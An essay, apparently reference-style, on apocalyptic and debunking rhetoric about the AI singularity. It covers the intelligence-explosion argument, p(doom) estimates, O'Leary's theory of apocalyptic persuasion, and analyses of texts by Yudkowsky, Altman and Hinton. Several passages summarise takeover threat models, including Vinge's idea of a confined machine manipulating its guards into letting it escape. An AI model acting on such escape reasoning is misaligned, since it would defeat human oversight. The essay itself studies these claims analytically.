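# Apocalyptic and debunking rhetoric in public talk about the AI singularity

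## What is claimed about the singularity, and who does the talking

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself so fast that humans can neither foresee nor control what follows. For decades the idea mainly interested a small circle of mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. Since 2023 heads of AI companies, ministers and newspaper columnists have argued about it in public, often in one of two styles. Apocalyptic rhetoric describes the present as the last stage before a final, total change, which may be ruin or salvation. Debunking dismisses such announcements by explaining why people make or believe them, without examining whether they are true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) presents fear of AI as the latest in a series of technological doomsdays that never arrived, after nuclear war,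 overpopulation and global warming. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately. Showing that a prediction rests on a false premise or weak evidence is refutation, which is harder than debunking.

The dispute no longer concerns a distant technology. In late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, among the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

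### The intelligence explosion

The central argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

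The philosopher David Chalmers took the argument apart to see what an opponent would have to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. Barring defeaters, humans will build AI before long.
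2. Barring defeaters, AI+ will follow AI soon after.
3. Barring defeaters, AI++ will follow AI+ soon after.

"Before long" here means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows much more time than most of its popular versions do. A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban, that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems. Campaigners who want to halt AI development often accept all three premises and hope to bring about a defeater.

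Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Premise 2 relies on the ordinary experience that people can improve a method once it works. (Copying a human brain in software would be an exception, because a more faithful copy is no cleverer.) Premise 3 is Good's idea, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks opponents do best to attack this thesis. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, there is no intelligence explosion, because even endless generations would together raise intelligence by only about 21%.

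Some critics deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require it to be. It requires only a capacity that amplifies itself and is linked to other capacities people care about, such as the ability to do science. One of the self-amplifying capacities he suggested in 2010 was programming ability, which is now a good part of what AI companies sell. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a later version of the argument, describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only new training runs, while chip production requires new factories. An explosion might need only the software loop, or it might need the slower loops as well.

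Two other writers gave the public its picture of the singularity. The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He stressed that nobody can see past that point, because the minds that shape events beyond it will be cleverer than the forecaster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on trends instead. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he claims that the pace of technological change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He also predicts that humans will merge with their machines and live as long as they wish. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expects a machine that can pass for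 a human in conversation in 2029 and the singularity in about 2045, and he bases these dates heavily on the falling price of computation. Chalmers distrusted that method because he thought progress depended more on finding the right algorithms than on faster hardware.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained on its blog (MIRI, 2007) that people mash these ideas into "Singularity paste". The ideas support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, if nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do, nobody can predict the year 2099 by extending a smooth curve past their arrival.

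### Three claims that travel together

The general public usually hears three claims together: that AI will soon surpass humans, that the change will be abrupt, and that humans will lose control. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

The researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff, so one can believe that machines will far surpass people without believing it will happen overnight. Loss of control is a separate claim, since Chalmers's premises don't cover what the machines would want or whether anyone could stop them. The legal philosopher John Danaher supplied the missing steps in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012). Doom requires an "unfriendliness thesis", that machines smarter than humans will very probably have goals opposed to human ones, and an "inevitability thesis", that people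 cannot avoid building such machines or stop them from achieving their goals.

The claims of unfriendliness and inevitability are both open to dispute. The usual argument for unfriendliness is that an intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, so a more intelligent one need not be kinder. Some moral philosophers disagree, holding that greater intelligence brings truer moral beliefs and that these beliefs motivate whoever has them. Danaher has some sympathy with that view but is not confident in it. Vinge argued for inevitability on the grounds that competition would defeat any ban and that confinement would fail. He thought a confined machine that could think a million times faster than its guards would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also let it escape. Defenders of containment answer that a machine can be intelligent without being powerful, and that people could safely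 use a confined machine's answers.

People's attitudes to the singularity depend on which claims they combine. Someone who expects superhuman machines and expects them to be friendly has reason to hurry. Someone who expects unfriendly machines by default, but thinks careful design can avoid them, is guardedly optimistic. Danaher suspected that this was the most common attitude among researchers in the area. Danaher also notes that superhuman AI would bring many of the same dangers even without an intelligence explosion. An argument against a sudden explosion therefore doesn't refute the predicted loss of control.

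### Superintelligence, existential risk and p(doom)

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The usual wording comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* explains that the reference to nearly all domains excludes systems that excel only at something like chess.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) arrived at the idea by sorting dangers according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential disaster is global and terminal. One of his examples is a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing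 the person who asked. The category also covers futures in which people survive but never develop into something "posthuman". In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) objects that this breadth puts nuclear holocaust in the same class as a fair and sustainable world without major technological progress. The objection is sound against Bostrom's definition but weaker against most public warnings, which are about extinction or a takeover by machines.

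P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among online rationalists, perhaps in a 2009 blog comment, and spread after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023. Estimates range from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to at least 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), with Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, below 0.01% and Yudkowsky above 95%. These figures are not all comparable, because some cover a decade and others a century, and some assume that superintelligence arrives. Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of extinction from building it at about 20%. A May 2023 newspaper headline gave only the 50% figure and described it as "doom". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given above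 50% as his personal impression and 10–20% after allowing for his colleagues' views. The choice of average also affects how high the reported risk is. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years was 5%, while a minority of high answers pulled the mean up to 14.4%.

### Arguments, rhetoric and frames

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion, and anyone can test whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. Rhetoric is the use of language to move an audience, including the choice of images, the display of authority and the timing of an announcement. Most texts about the singularity contain both. Vinge opens by forecasting that the human era will soon end and gives his reasons only afterwards. Some rhetoric on both sides contains hardly any argument. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone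 who reads a blog post about a newspaper article on the singularity, takes in none of the theses and concludes that it is all "geek religion".

A frame is the choice of what to include and emphasize in a text, which shapes what its audience takes an issue to be about. Axios' *The singularity is here, again*, a June 2023 brief for general readers, contains both the extinction story and the story of immortality through merger with machines. But it frames the issue as Silicon Valley's credulity, through the label "Threat level: Minimal", the phrase "singularity believers" and a reminder of rich Californians buying bunkers in New Zealand. Another editor could have selected differently from the same facts and made it a story about safety or business. Because a frame need not contain any falsehood, a fact-check seldom settles a dispute about it.

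### From specialists to the public

Chalmers remarked in 2010 that discussion of the singularity happened mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject a wider and more respectable readership, helped by a public recommendation from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. According to IEEE's *Hyper Intelligence*, the book formalised many of the key arguments about when a machine might improve its own design. Grba complains that Bostrom describes how a superintelligence might take over the world but merely assumes that one could exist. This is too harsh, since the book has a chapter on possible routes to superintelligence, though Grba is right that Bostrom could not point to a working example.

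OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two open letters followed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The letter listed both present and future worries: propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and eventually more than 30,000 others. No leading laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It specified no mechanism, probability or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The signatories included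 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio.

In 2025 the warnings grew longer and more specific. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and several colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027*. It follows the automation of AI research month by month to two endings, one of which has the machines exterminating humanity. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. By September 2026, current staff were raising the alarm. A researcher resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning of extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the risk above 10% within a decade.

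### The speakers

Company leaders have the largest audiences and speak of both cures and catastrophe. Researchers inside the companies have first-hand knowledge of unreleased systems, but their employers pay them and can dismiss them. Safety campaigners such as Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute want governments to stop or slow development. Critics of present harms, including the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and Grba, argue that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI already does. They are easily confused with technical sceptics like LeCun, who are often enthusiastic about AI and doubt that it will be dangerous in the way campaigners describe. Politicians and officials join in when there is something to regulate or promote. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has given a p(doom) of about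 15%. Journalists report all this and sometimes take part, as the technology columnists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton did when they published their own figures.

Few prominent people stay in one of these roles. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company in July. Christiano went from OpenAI to head research at a government safety institute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described in a 2024 essay how AI might defeat most diseases within a decade or so, and in 2025 gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These predictions are compatible, since a technology powerful enough to defeat most diseases might well be powerful enough to cause a disaster. Chalmers, who had no company to promote, listed the end of disease and the end of the human race in the same paragraph.

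Good also held both views, though decades apart. Good opened the 1960s essay by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and later added that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by James Barrat, notes that later writers almost always leave out both the hopeful opening and the proviso. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

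## What makes talk about AI apocalyptic

In both Good's early hope and his later fear, people make one last invention, and everything afterwards depends on how it turns out. Scholars of religion and rhetoric call this pattern apocalyptic, using the word more narrowly than newspapers do. According to The Conversation's *How ‘apocalypse’ became a secular as well as religious idea* (2024), journalists now commonly apply the word to climate change and pandemics, where it means little more than a very large disaster. The original Greek word means an unveiling. In *Ends and Means*, a review of three books on the subject, the literary scholar James Berger describes the apocalypse as a final and complete catastrophe that also clarifies, because it separates good from evil and true from false.

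Apocalyptic rhetoric is persuasive speech that describes the present as the last stage before a final, total change. Each part of this definition rules something out. A forecast that AI will eliminate ten million jobs describes a large change, but not a final or total one. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable, which is final and total, but they don't think the present is the last stage before it happens. A researcher who privately calculates a high risk of extinction next year isn't trying to persuade anyone. The change can be ruin, salvation, or both. The Book of Revelation, for example, ends with everlasting punishment for the Beast's followers and with the Saints' sufferings put right.

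Biblical scholars use a stricter definition. John Collins defines an apocalypse as a kind of literature in which a human being receives a revelation from a divine or otherworldly source, usually in symbols and within a story. Prominent texts about AI don't fit this definition, because their writers don't claim to have received such a revelation. Modern talk about AI can therefore be apocalyptic only by resemblance, and scholars disagree about how close the resemblance must be.

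### Time, evil and authority

In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), the communication scholar Stephen O'Leary gave the fullest account of how apocalyptic speech persuades. Earlier scholars had attributed movements that expect the end of the world to a single cause, such as class conflict, the shock of modernisation or mass mental illness. Reilly explains in *The Long View* (2001) that O'Leary doubted there was one cause but noticed that believers in very different periods argue in much the same way. O'Leary therefore proposed taking seriously the possibility that the arguments convince people.

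Apocalyptic arguments have three recurring themes: evil, time and authority. The problem of evil is why a good God would allow so much suffering. The apocalyptic answer is a claim about time, that God will soon end the suffering and the final accounting will justify all the suffering in history. An audience will accept this claim only if it trusts the speaker's way of knowing, so the speaker also needs an authority, such as a vision, a sacred text or a calculation.

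O'Leary tested the theory on two American cases. William Miller, a farmer in upstate New York, calculated from numbers in the biblical prophets that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers later settled on October 22, 1844, which became known as the Great Disappointment. Hal Lindsey, a popular author, reasoned that the last generation began with the founding of Israel in 1948. Allowing forty years for a generation, he suggested that 1988 would be a reasonable date for Christ to take believers up to heaven. Miller and his colleagues invited criticism and answered it in print, which Lindsey never did. But Miller's movement collapsed, while Lindsey's outlived its date, partly because he had been tentative enough to avoid outright refutation. Vinge and Kurzweil took the same risk as Miller when they committed themselves to particular years for the arrival of superhuman or human-level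 machines.

O'Leary also distinguishes between tragic and comic plots, terms that go back to Aristotle. In a tragic plot, good and evil characters move towards an inevitable catastrophe, and sin leads to revenge. In a comic plot, the characters are foolish or mistaken rather than wicked, they learn from their mistakes, and the story ends in reconciliation. (A comic apocalypse need not be funny.) An audience can respond to a tragic plot by repenting, choosing the right side and waiting, while in a comic plot people can still correct the mistake.

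Movements can change from one plot to the other. Many of Miller's followers had campaigned against slavery and alcohol, and turned to prophecy after years of rallies had achieved little. The opposite happened in the 1980s. Conservative Christians who had thought America was doomed gained influence under Ronald Reagan, and needed a reason to reform the country. Lindsey then told readers that they could keep America from falling under the Antichrist's control until the end came.

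O'Leary recommends keeping the apocalypse in the comic plot, so that people can dread disasters without becoming fatalistic. Reilly doubts that this lowers the stakes, since a persecution still kills its victims even if it turns out not to be the last one. Berger objects that O'Leary's theory misses the desire for the end. Miller wrote about Christ's arrival with an excitement that O'Leary himself compares to orgasm, and Berger thinks a theory of argument cannot explain such joy or the hatred of the world that accompanies it. This gap matters more for explaining why people enjoy apocalyptic texts than for deciding whether a text is apocalyptic.

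In a 1997 essay, O'Leary extended the theory to a secular case, the prediction that a major earthquake would strike New Madrid, Missouri, in December 1990. The prediction caused widespread panic in the Midwest. The sociologist Daniel Bell had distinguished prophecy from prediction, but O'Leary argues that the two share features of form and content, and that both work on an audience through anxiety, hope, fear and excitement about what is coming. If O'Leary is right, a speaker's prediction can still be apocalyptic without mentioning God.

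### The machine heaven

While O'Leary's themes concern how people argue, the religion scholar Robert Geraci looked at people's hopes. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identifies three marks of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci then looks for these marks in popular science books, chiefly by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

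Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, sets out the parallels. Alienation appears as frustration with the body, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about dying. The new world is virtual and inhabited by superhuman machines and human minds copied into computers. It spreads until the universe becomes a thinking machine, which Kurzweil describes as the universe waking up. The copied minds get new bodies, first robots and later simulations. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern rather than a particular body, so they also expect that enough computing power could bring back the dead.

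Technological evolution takes God's place in this scheme. Moravec and Kurzweil believe it leads inevitably to the singularity, much as ancient writers believed history followed a divine plan. Geraci admits that not every author in the genre fits it. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

Geraci also claims that the Jewish and Christian background of Western culture caused these beliefs, based partly on a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, a Japanese religion, sacred power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed robots. Popular books on Japanese robots mention such connections between Shinto and robots but don't promise escape from the body. The comparison makes religious influence more plausible, but Japan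 and the United States differ in many other ways that might affect what their authors write about robots.

Geraci's marks of apocalyptic thinking fit Kurzweil better than they fit the people who now warn about AI. A campaigner who fears extinction usually wants the existing world to continue and people to keep the bodies they have. O'Leary's themes are more useful for comparing promises with warnings because they don't specify what the final change will be like.

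### Hope, despair and prophets

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied both moods through fieldwork. She attended a two-day conference in Britain, where about sixty people, mostly young men, discussed using technology to abolish suffering and death. She also read discussions on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Her example of existential hope came from the conference. One speaker argued that there was a strong moral duty to eliminate unpleasant experience in all sentient beings, and the discussion moved on to descendants who might no longer be recognisably human.

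The existential despair came from LessWrong, where in 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to build it. It might also punish the dead, through simulated copies of them. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Other members compared the idea to the hell they had learned about in Sunday school and to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite.

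In 2016, during Singler's research, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A speaker at the conference was pleased to have won a bet on when this would happen, while some people online wrote that they were now scared. Singler sees anxiety behind both hope and despair, because people who long to transform human beings are unhappy with what humans are. She also argues that both groups used visions of the future to pass moral judgement on the present and urge people to act. Evidence from one conference and one forum can show that these attitudes exist, but not how common they are. If hope counts as a form of anxiety, it is also hard to think of a strong opinion about the future that wouldn't count as one.

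In the newest work in this line, *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that famous executives, researchers and authors who speak about AI's future re-enact the role of the Hebrew prophets, who warned their communities in times of crisis and showed them a way to survive. "Prophetic memory" is their term for a set of patterns from the biblical tradition that speakers use without intending to or noticing it. Lagerkvist and her colleagues read tweets, books, interviews and press articles closely, in the manner of biblical commentary. Their subjects include Altman, Musk, Hinton, Yudkowsky and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

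The best argument Lagerkvist and colleagues make is that mixing good and bad news gives a speaker power, because it both disturbs and reassures an audience. A prophet who announced disaster also gave people hope, because the warning meant that God still cared about them. Altman wrote in 2022 that people could cure all diseases and colonise space, and in 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

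The study covers speakers who were prominent in the international press in 2023 and is not presented as a complete survey of what was said about AI. Its texts were found by searching for AI combined with words such as "apocalypse" and "doomsday", so the sample would contain apocalyptic texts whatever the rest of the coverage was like. The study therefore can't show how common such texts are. Measuring that requires content analysis, which counts features across many texts.

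### Three texts, coded

O'Leary's categories are easiest to judge when applied to particular texts. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the best-known book-length warning. Altman's blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is a promise by the head of a leading company. In December 2024, Hinton repeated to the BBC his estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years.

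| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Altman | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No date, but extinction follows once anyone builds superintelligence | The decisive threshold is already behind us | Within thirty years, with no turning point |
| Evil | Machines indifferent to people, and developers who rush ahead | Disease, scarcity and ignorance | None beyond the extinction itself |
| Authority | Argument, and decades of work on the problem | First-hand knowledge of building the systems | A pioneer's reputation |
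| Plot | Tragic unless people stop | Comic | None |

The book fits the category well in some respects. It describes a final and total change and urges readers to treat the present as the last chance to prevent it. Yudkowsky was just as stark in 2024, when he told the Guardian that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50". His career also resembles the path O'Leary traced among Miller's followers. After years of trying to make AI friendly, he concluded that humanity was not on course to be ready in time.

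But O'Leary's categories fit the book's treatment of evil and its plot less well. Its machines kill without malice, because people are in the way of goals that training produced by accident. The developers are mostly reckless or mistaken, which is how O'Leary describes the characters of a comedy, yet the story ends in total catastrophe. The ending also depends on a choice, whereas Miller's followers proposed no way to prevent the end they expected. Yudkowsky and Soares devote the last part of the book to an international ban on building superintelligence, a demand that would be pointless if they thought the catastrophe inevitable.

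Altman opens *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, can return, so the image presents the change as irreversible. In the next paragraph, Altman names the evils of the present age, in which people still die of disease and cannot easily travel to space. Later he suggests that some people will choose to "plug in" to computers through brain implants, which is close to the transformed body that Geraci describes. The text therefore has more of the traditional religious content than Yudkowsky and Soares's book does, although it contains no doom.

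Altman's word "gentle" makes his post hard to classify as apocalyptic. He remarks that the approach of superintelligence has been less weird than one would expect, and predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, so the change he describes is hardly total. Fortune (2025) reported that he also predicted systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. Some readers called this shameless hype. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected instead to the story Altman tells. Mowshowitz thinks that things will not be fine by default, and that Altman was trying to persuade readers that they would be. Altman does say that the good outcome depends on getting AI to do what people want, but the post's tone suggests that somebody will solve that problem.

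Hinton's estimate barely fits the apocalyptic pattern. It contains an end, but no story that leads to it, no culprit and no claim that the present is the last stage. The only theme clearly present is authority, since people repeat the number because of who Hinton is. Hinton did speak apocalyptically in 2023, when he described a sudden change of mind about how intelligent the machines would become and asked "How do we survive that?" Lagerkvist and colleagues add a religious image that Hinton did not use, describing this as "being hit by a flame of insight", which turns a scientist's change of opinion into something like the calling of a prophet.

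### Prophecies, warnings and estimates

The three texts also make different kinds of claim. A prophecy is a claim that something will happen. A conditional warning is a claim that it will happen if people do, or fail to do, a particular thing. A risk estimate gives the probability that it will happen. Audiences easily confuse these when the event is human extinction.

A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Let *b* be the probability that somebody builds superintelligence within a given period, and *d* the probability that everyone dies if somebody does. Leaving aside other ways in which AI might kill everyone, the overall risk is

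*b* × *d*.

Yudkowsky and Soares put *d* close to 1 and want governments to make *b* small. If a ban brought *b* down to 0.15, the overall risk would be about 15%, in the middle of Hinton's range. A book that sounds certain can therefore be arithmetically compatible with an estimate that sounds moderate. But Hinton expects machines much more intelligent than people, which implies a high *b*, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about *d*. A newspaper that describes one side as certain of doom and the other as doubtful obscures this disagreement about *d*.

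Prophecies and conditional warnings also fail in different ways. Miller's followers made a prediction that had failed by October 23, 1844. If people heed a conditional warning, nothing can refute it, because its condition is never met. In the Bible, for example, Jonah told the city of Nineveh that it would fall in forty days, but the people repented and the city survived. Jonah didn't say "if", so grammar is not a reliable guide to whether a speaker means a prophecy or a warning. Under one of the biblical tests that Lagerkvist and colleagues list, a prophet is false if his predictions fail. Jonah would count as a false prophet by that test because the people heeded him.

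A probability estimate is even harder to refute than a prophecy. Suppose one person gives AI a 15% chance of causing extinction by some date, another gives it 0.01%, and the date passes safely. The first person gave this outcome an 85% chance and the second gave it 99.99%, so the evidence favours the second by only about 1.2 to 1. If the first person had put the chance of extinction at 95%, the evidence would favour the second by about 20 to 1. Weather forecasters can build a reputation over thousands of days, but nobody can do that with human extinction. A modest estimate is therefore safer for the speaker's reputation than a prophecy, but that does not make it better founded, and readers still have to ask where the number came from.

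O'Leary's doubts about Bell's distinction therefore seem partly right. An estimate can frighten people as much as a prophecy does, and in that sense the two are similar as rhetoric, but they are still different claims about the world because different evidence counts against them.

### Do scholars find apocalypse wherever they look?

The political theorist Judith Shklar and the philosopher Hans Blumenberg raised this worry in the 1960s, when it was fashionable to call communism a secular apocalypse. Shklar objected that communists did not promise eternal salvation, and that historians of ideas usually learn more by drawing distinctions than by finding continuities. Blumenberg added that the comparison often served as a weapon, since it makes a modern belief look like a religious one that won't admit its origin. Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter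 of the book *Apocalypse without God*, argues that scholars have mostly ignored both criticisms, and identifies the faulty inference behind much of their work:

1. If a religious apocalyptic tradition influenced a text, the text will contain images like those of the tradition.
2. This text contains such images.
3. Therefore the tradition influenced it.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A wet driveway doesn't prove that it rained, because a sprinkler could also have wet it. Jones's main example is George W. Bush's 2001 speech announcing air strikes on Afghanistan, in which he said that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars heard an allusion to Revelation, where the powerful hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones's simpler explanation is that the Taliban were hiding in caves.

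Much of the evidence for prophetic memory consists of phrases that need not come from the Bible. When Altman said in an interview that "we'll see in the coming years" a serious challenge to Google, Lagerkvist and colleagues connected the verb "see" with the Hebrew words for a seer. They concede that the phrase may sound commonplace but reply that what matters is who says it. An executive's importance, however, is not evidence that the phrase came from the Bible. They also connect Harari's warning of a universe of "utter darkness" with Jeremiah's vision of the heavens without light, but darkness is an obvious image for a universe without consciousness. Harari denies being a prophet, and they answer that the prophet Amos denied it too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as prophetic, nothing Harari could say would count against the theory.

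Jones proposes a stricter rule, that scholars should claim religious influence only where a secular author explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts. Friedrich Engels meets this standard because he praised the Reformation preacher Thomas Müntzer and interpreted Müntzer's kingdom of God as a communist ideal. The case for prophetic memory does not, since Lagerkvist and colleagues acknowledge that none of their subjects explicitly invokes the prophets. Geraci's case is stronger but not conclusive, because Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion, which refers explicitly to religion but not to its apocalyptic texts.

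Defenders of the wider approach can answer that a strict rule will miss real cases, because traditions often influence people without their knowing it. Lagerkvist and colleagues rely on this idea, and think that unnoticed patterns are powerful because nobody examines them. Jones accepts that the rule will miss some cases. The rule implies only that nobody can know whether there was influence, not that there was none, and a scholar may still describe a similarity without claiming that one text influenced the other. This seems right, because when speakers are unaware of an influence, later readers are seldom in a better position to detect it.

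Applying the rule also takes common sense, because the word "apocalypse" has long been secular as well as religious. At the launch of Tesla's Cybertruck in 2023, Musk joked that the apocalypse could come at any moment and that the company had "the finest in apocalypse technology". Lagerkvist and colleagues interpret the truck as reassurance for people who fear the end. But the joke is poor evidence that Musk was drawing on the Book of Revelation.

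The definition of apocalyptic rhetoric given above avoids much of this dispute because it concerns what a text does, not where its images came from. Yudkowsky and Soares can describe the present as the last chance before extinction without having inherited anything from Daniel or Revelation. But a formal definition also groups dissimilar things together. Blumenberg pointed out that in religious accounts of the end an event breaks into history from outside, while believers in progress extend a process that is already under way. Kurzweil's smooth curves belong with progress, even though he expects them to lead to immortality. Vinge's horizon, beyond which no forecast works, is closer to the religious pattern, though the machines that create it come from human laboratories.

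Blumenberg's point about weapons also applies to AI. Jones warns that the word "apocalyptic" makes people look bizarre and irrational even when a scholar doesn't intend it, and so can damage reputations based on a guess. Some critics go much further than pointing out a resemblance. *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, a critique of Geraci's work from the study of race and religion, presents apocalyptic AI and the idea of existential risk as parts of a strategy for maintaining white dominance. Whatever the merits of that thesis, it concerns what talk of extinction does for the people who engage in it, not whether a machine could escape human control.

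### What the label shows about truth

The anthropologist Steve Rayner observes in *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe* that prophecies of doom typically involve a force greater than human beings and a demand for moral reform, and that modern warnings keep these features while claiming a scientific basis. A true warning could easily have both features. If AI did threaten everyone, an accurate description would include such a force, and a decent person would demand that people change course. Calling a warning apocalyptic does not show that it is false, so anyone who infers falsehood from its religious form needs to argue for that inference.

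The label "apocalyptic" gives a reader some reason for care. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) suggests that if people are fascinated by stories of the end, they probably find such predictions more attractive than they should. According to *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, habits of thought from older movements can also lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks, as well as overestimate them, and to become fatalistic about reducing them. People who expect technology to save the world may be as biased as those who expect it to end the world. A reader can use O'Leary's themes to check the evidence for the timing, the account of what is wrong and the speaker's means of knowing.

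Some of the predictions that scholars have classed together in this way have failed, and others have come true. The predicted New Madrid earthquake did not happen. In 2022 Altman predicted that language models would eventually add to scientific knowledge, a remark that Lagerkvist and colleagues quote as an example of prophetic vision. The computer-checked Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI published in September 2026 shows that he was right.

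## Dismissal by origin: religion, science fiction and failed prophecy

People who dismiss a warning because it resembles religion are usually making a debunking argument. The general form is:

1. People hold the belief because of some process, such as upbringing, fear or wishful thinking.
2. The process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence that it is true.

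A thermometer with a stuck needle shows the limits of this reasoning. If the needle points to 20°C whatever the weather, its reading is no evidence that the temperature is 20°C, or that it isn't. Showing that it isn't would require a working thermometer, just as refuting a claim requires independent evidence.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the same result. Learning that people believe a claim changes the odds on it by the factor

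P(people believe it, if it is true) / P(people believe it, if it is false).

If evidence is equally likely whether or not a claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of the claim don't change. For example, a reader might give an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and then hear that many AI researchers fear one. If researchers would be 90% likely to voice that fear with a real danger and 60% likely without one, the reader's estimate should rise to about 14%. If they would be 90% likely to voice it either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. A successful debunking argument cancels the rise but gives no reason to go below 10%.

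The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its source alone. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but chemists accept the ring because of later experiments. Someone who rejected it because it came from a daydream would be ignoring those experiments.

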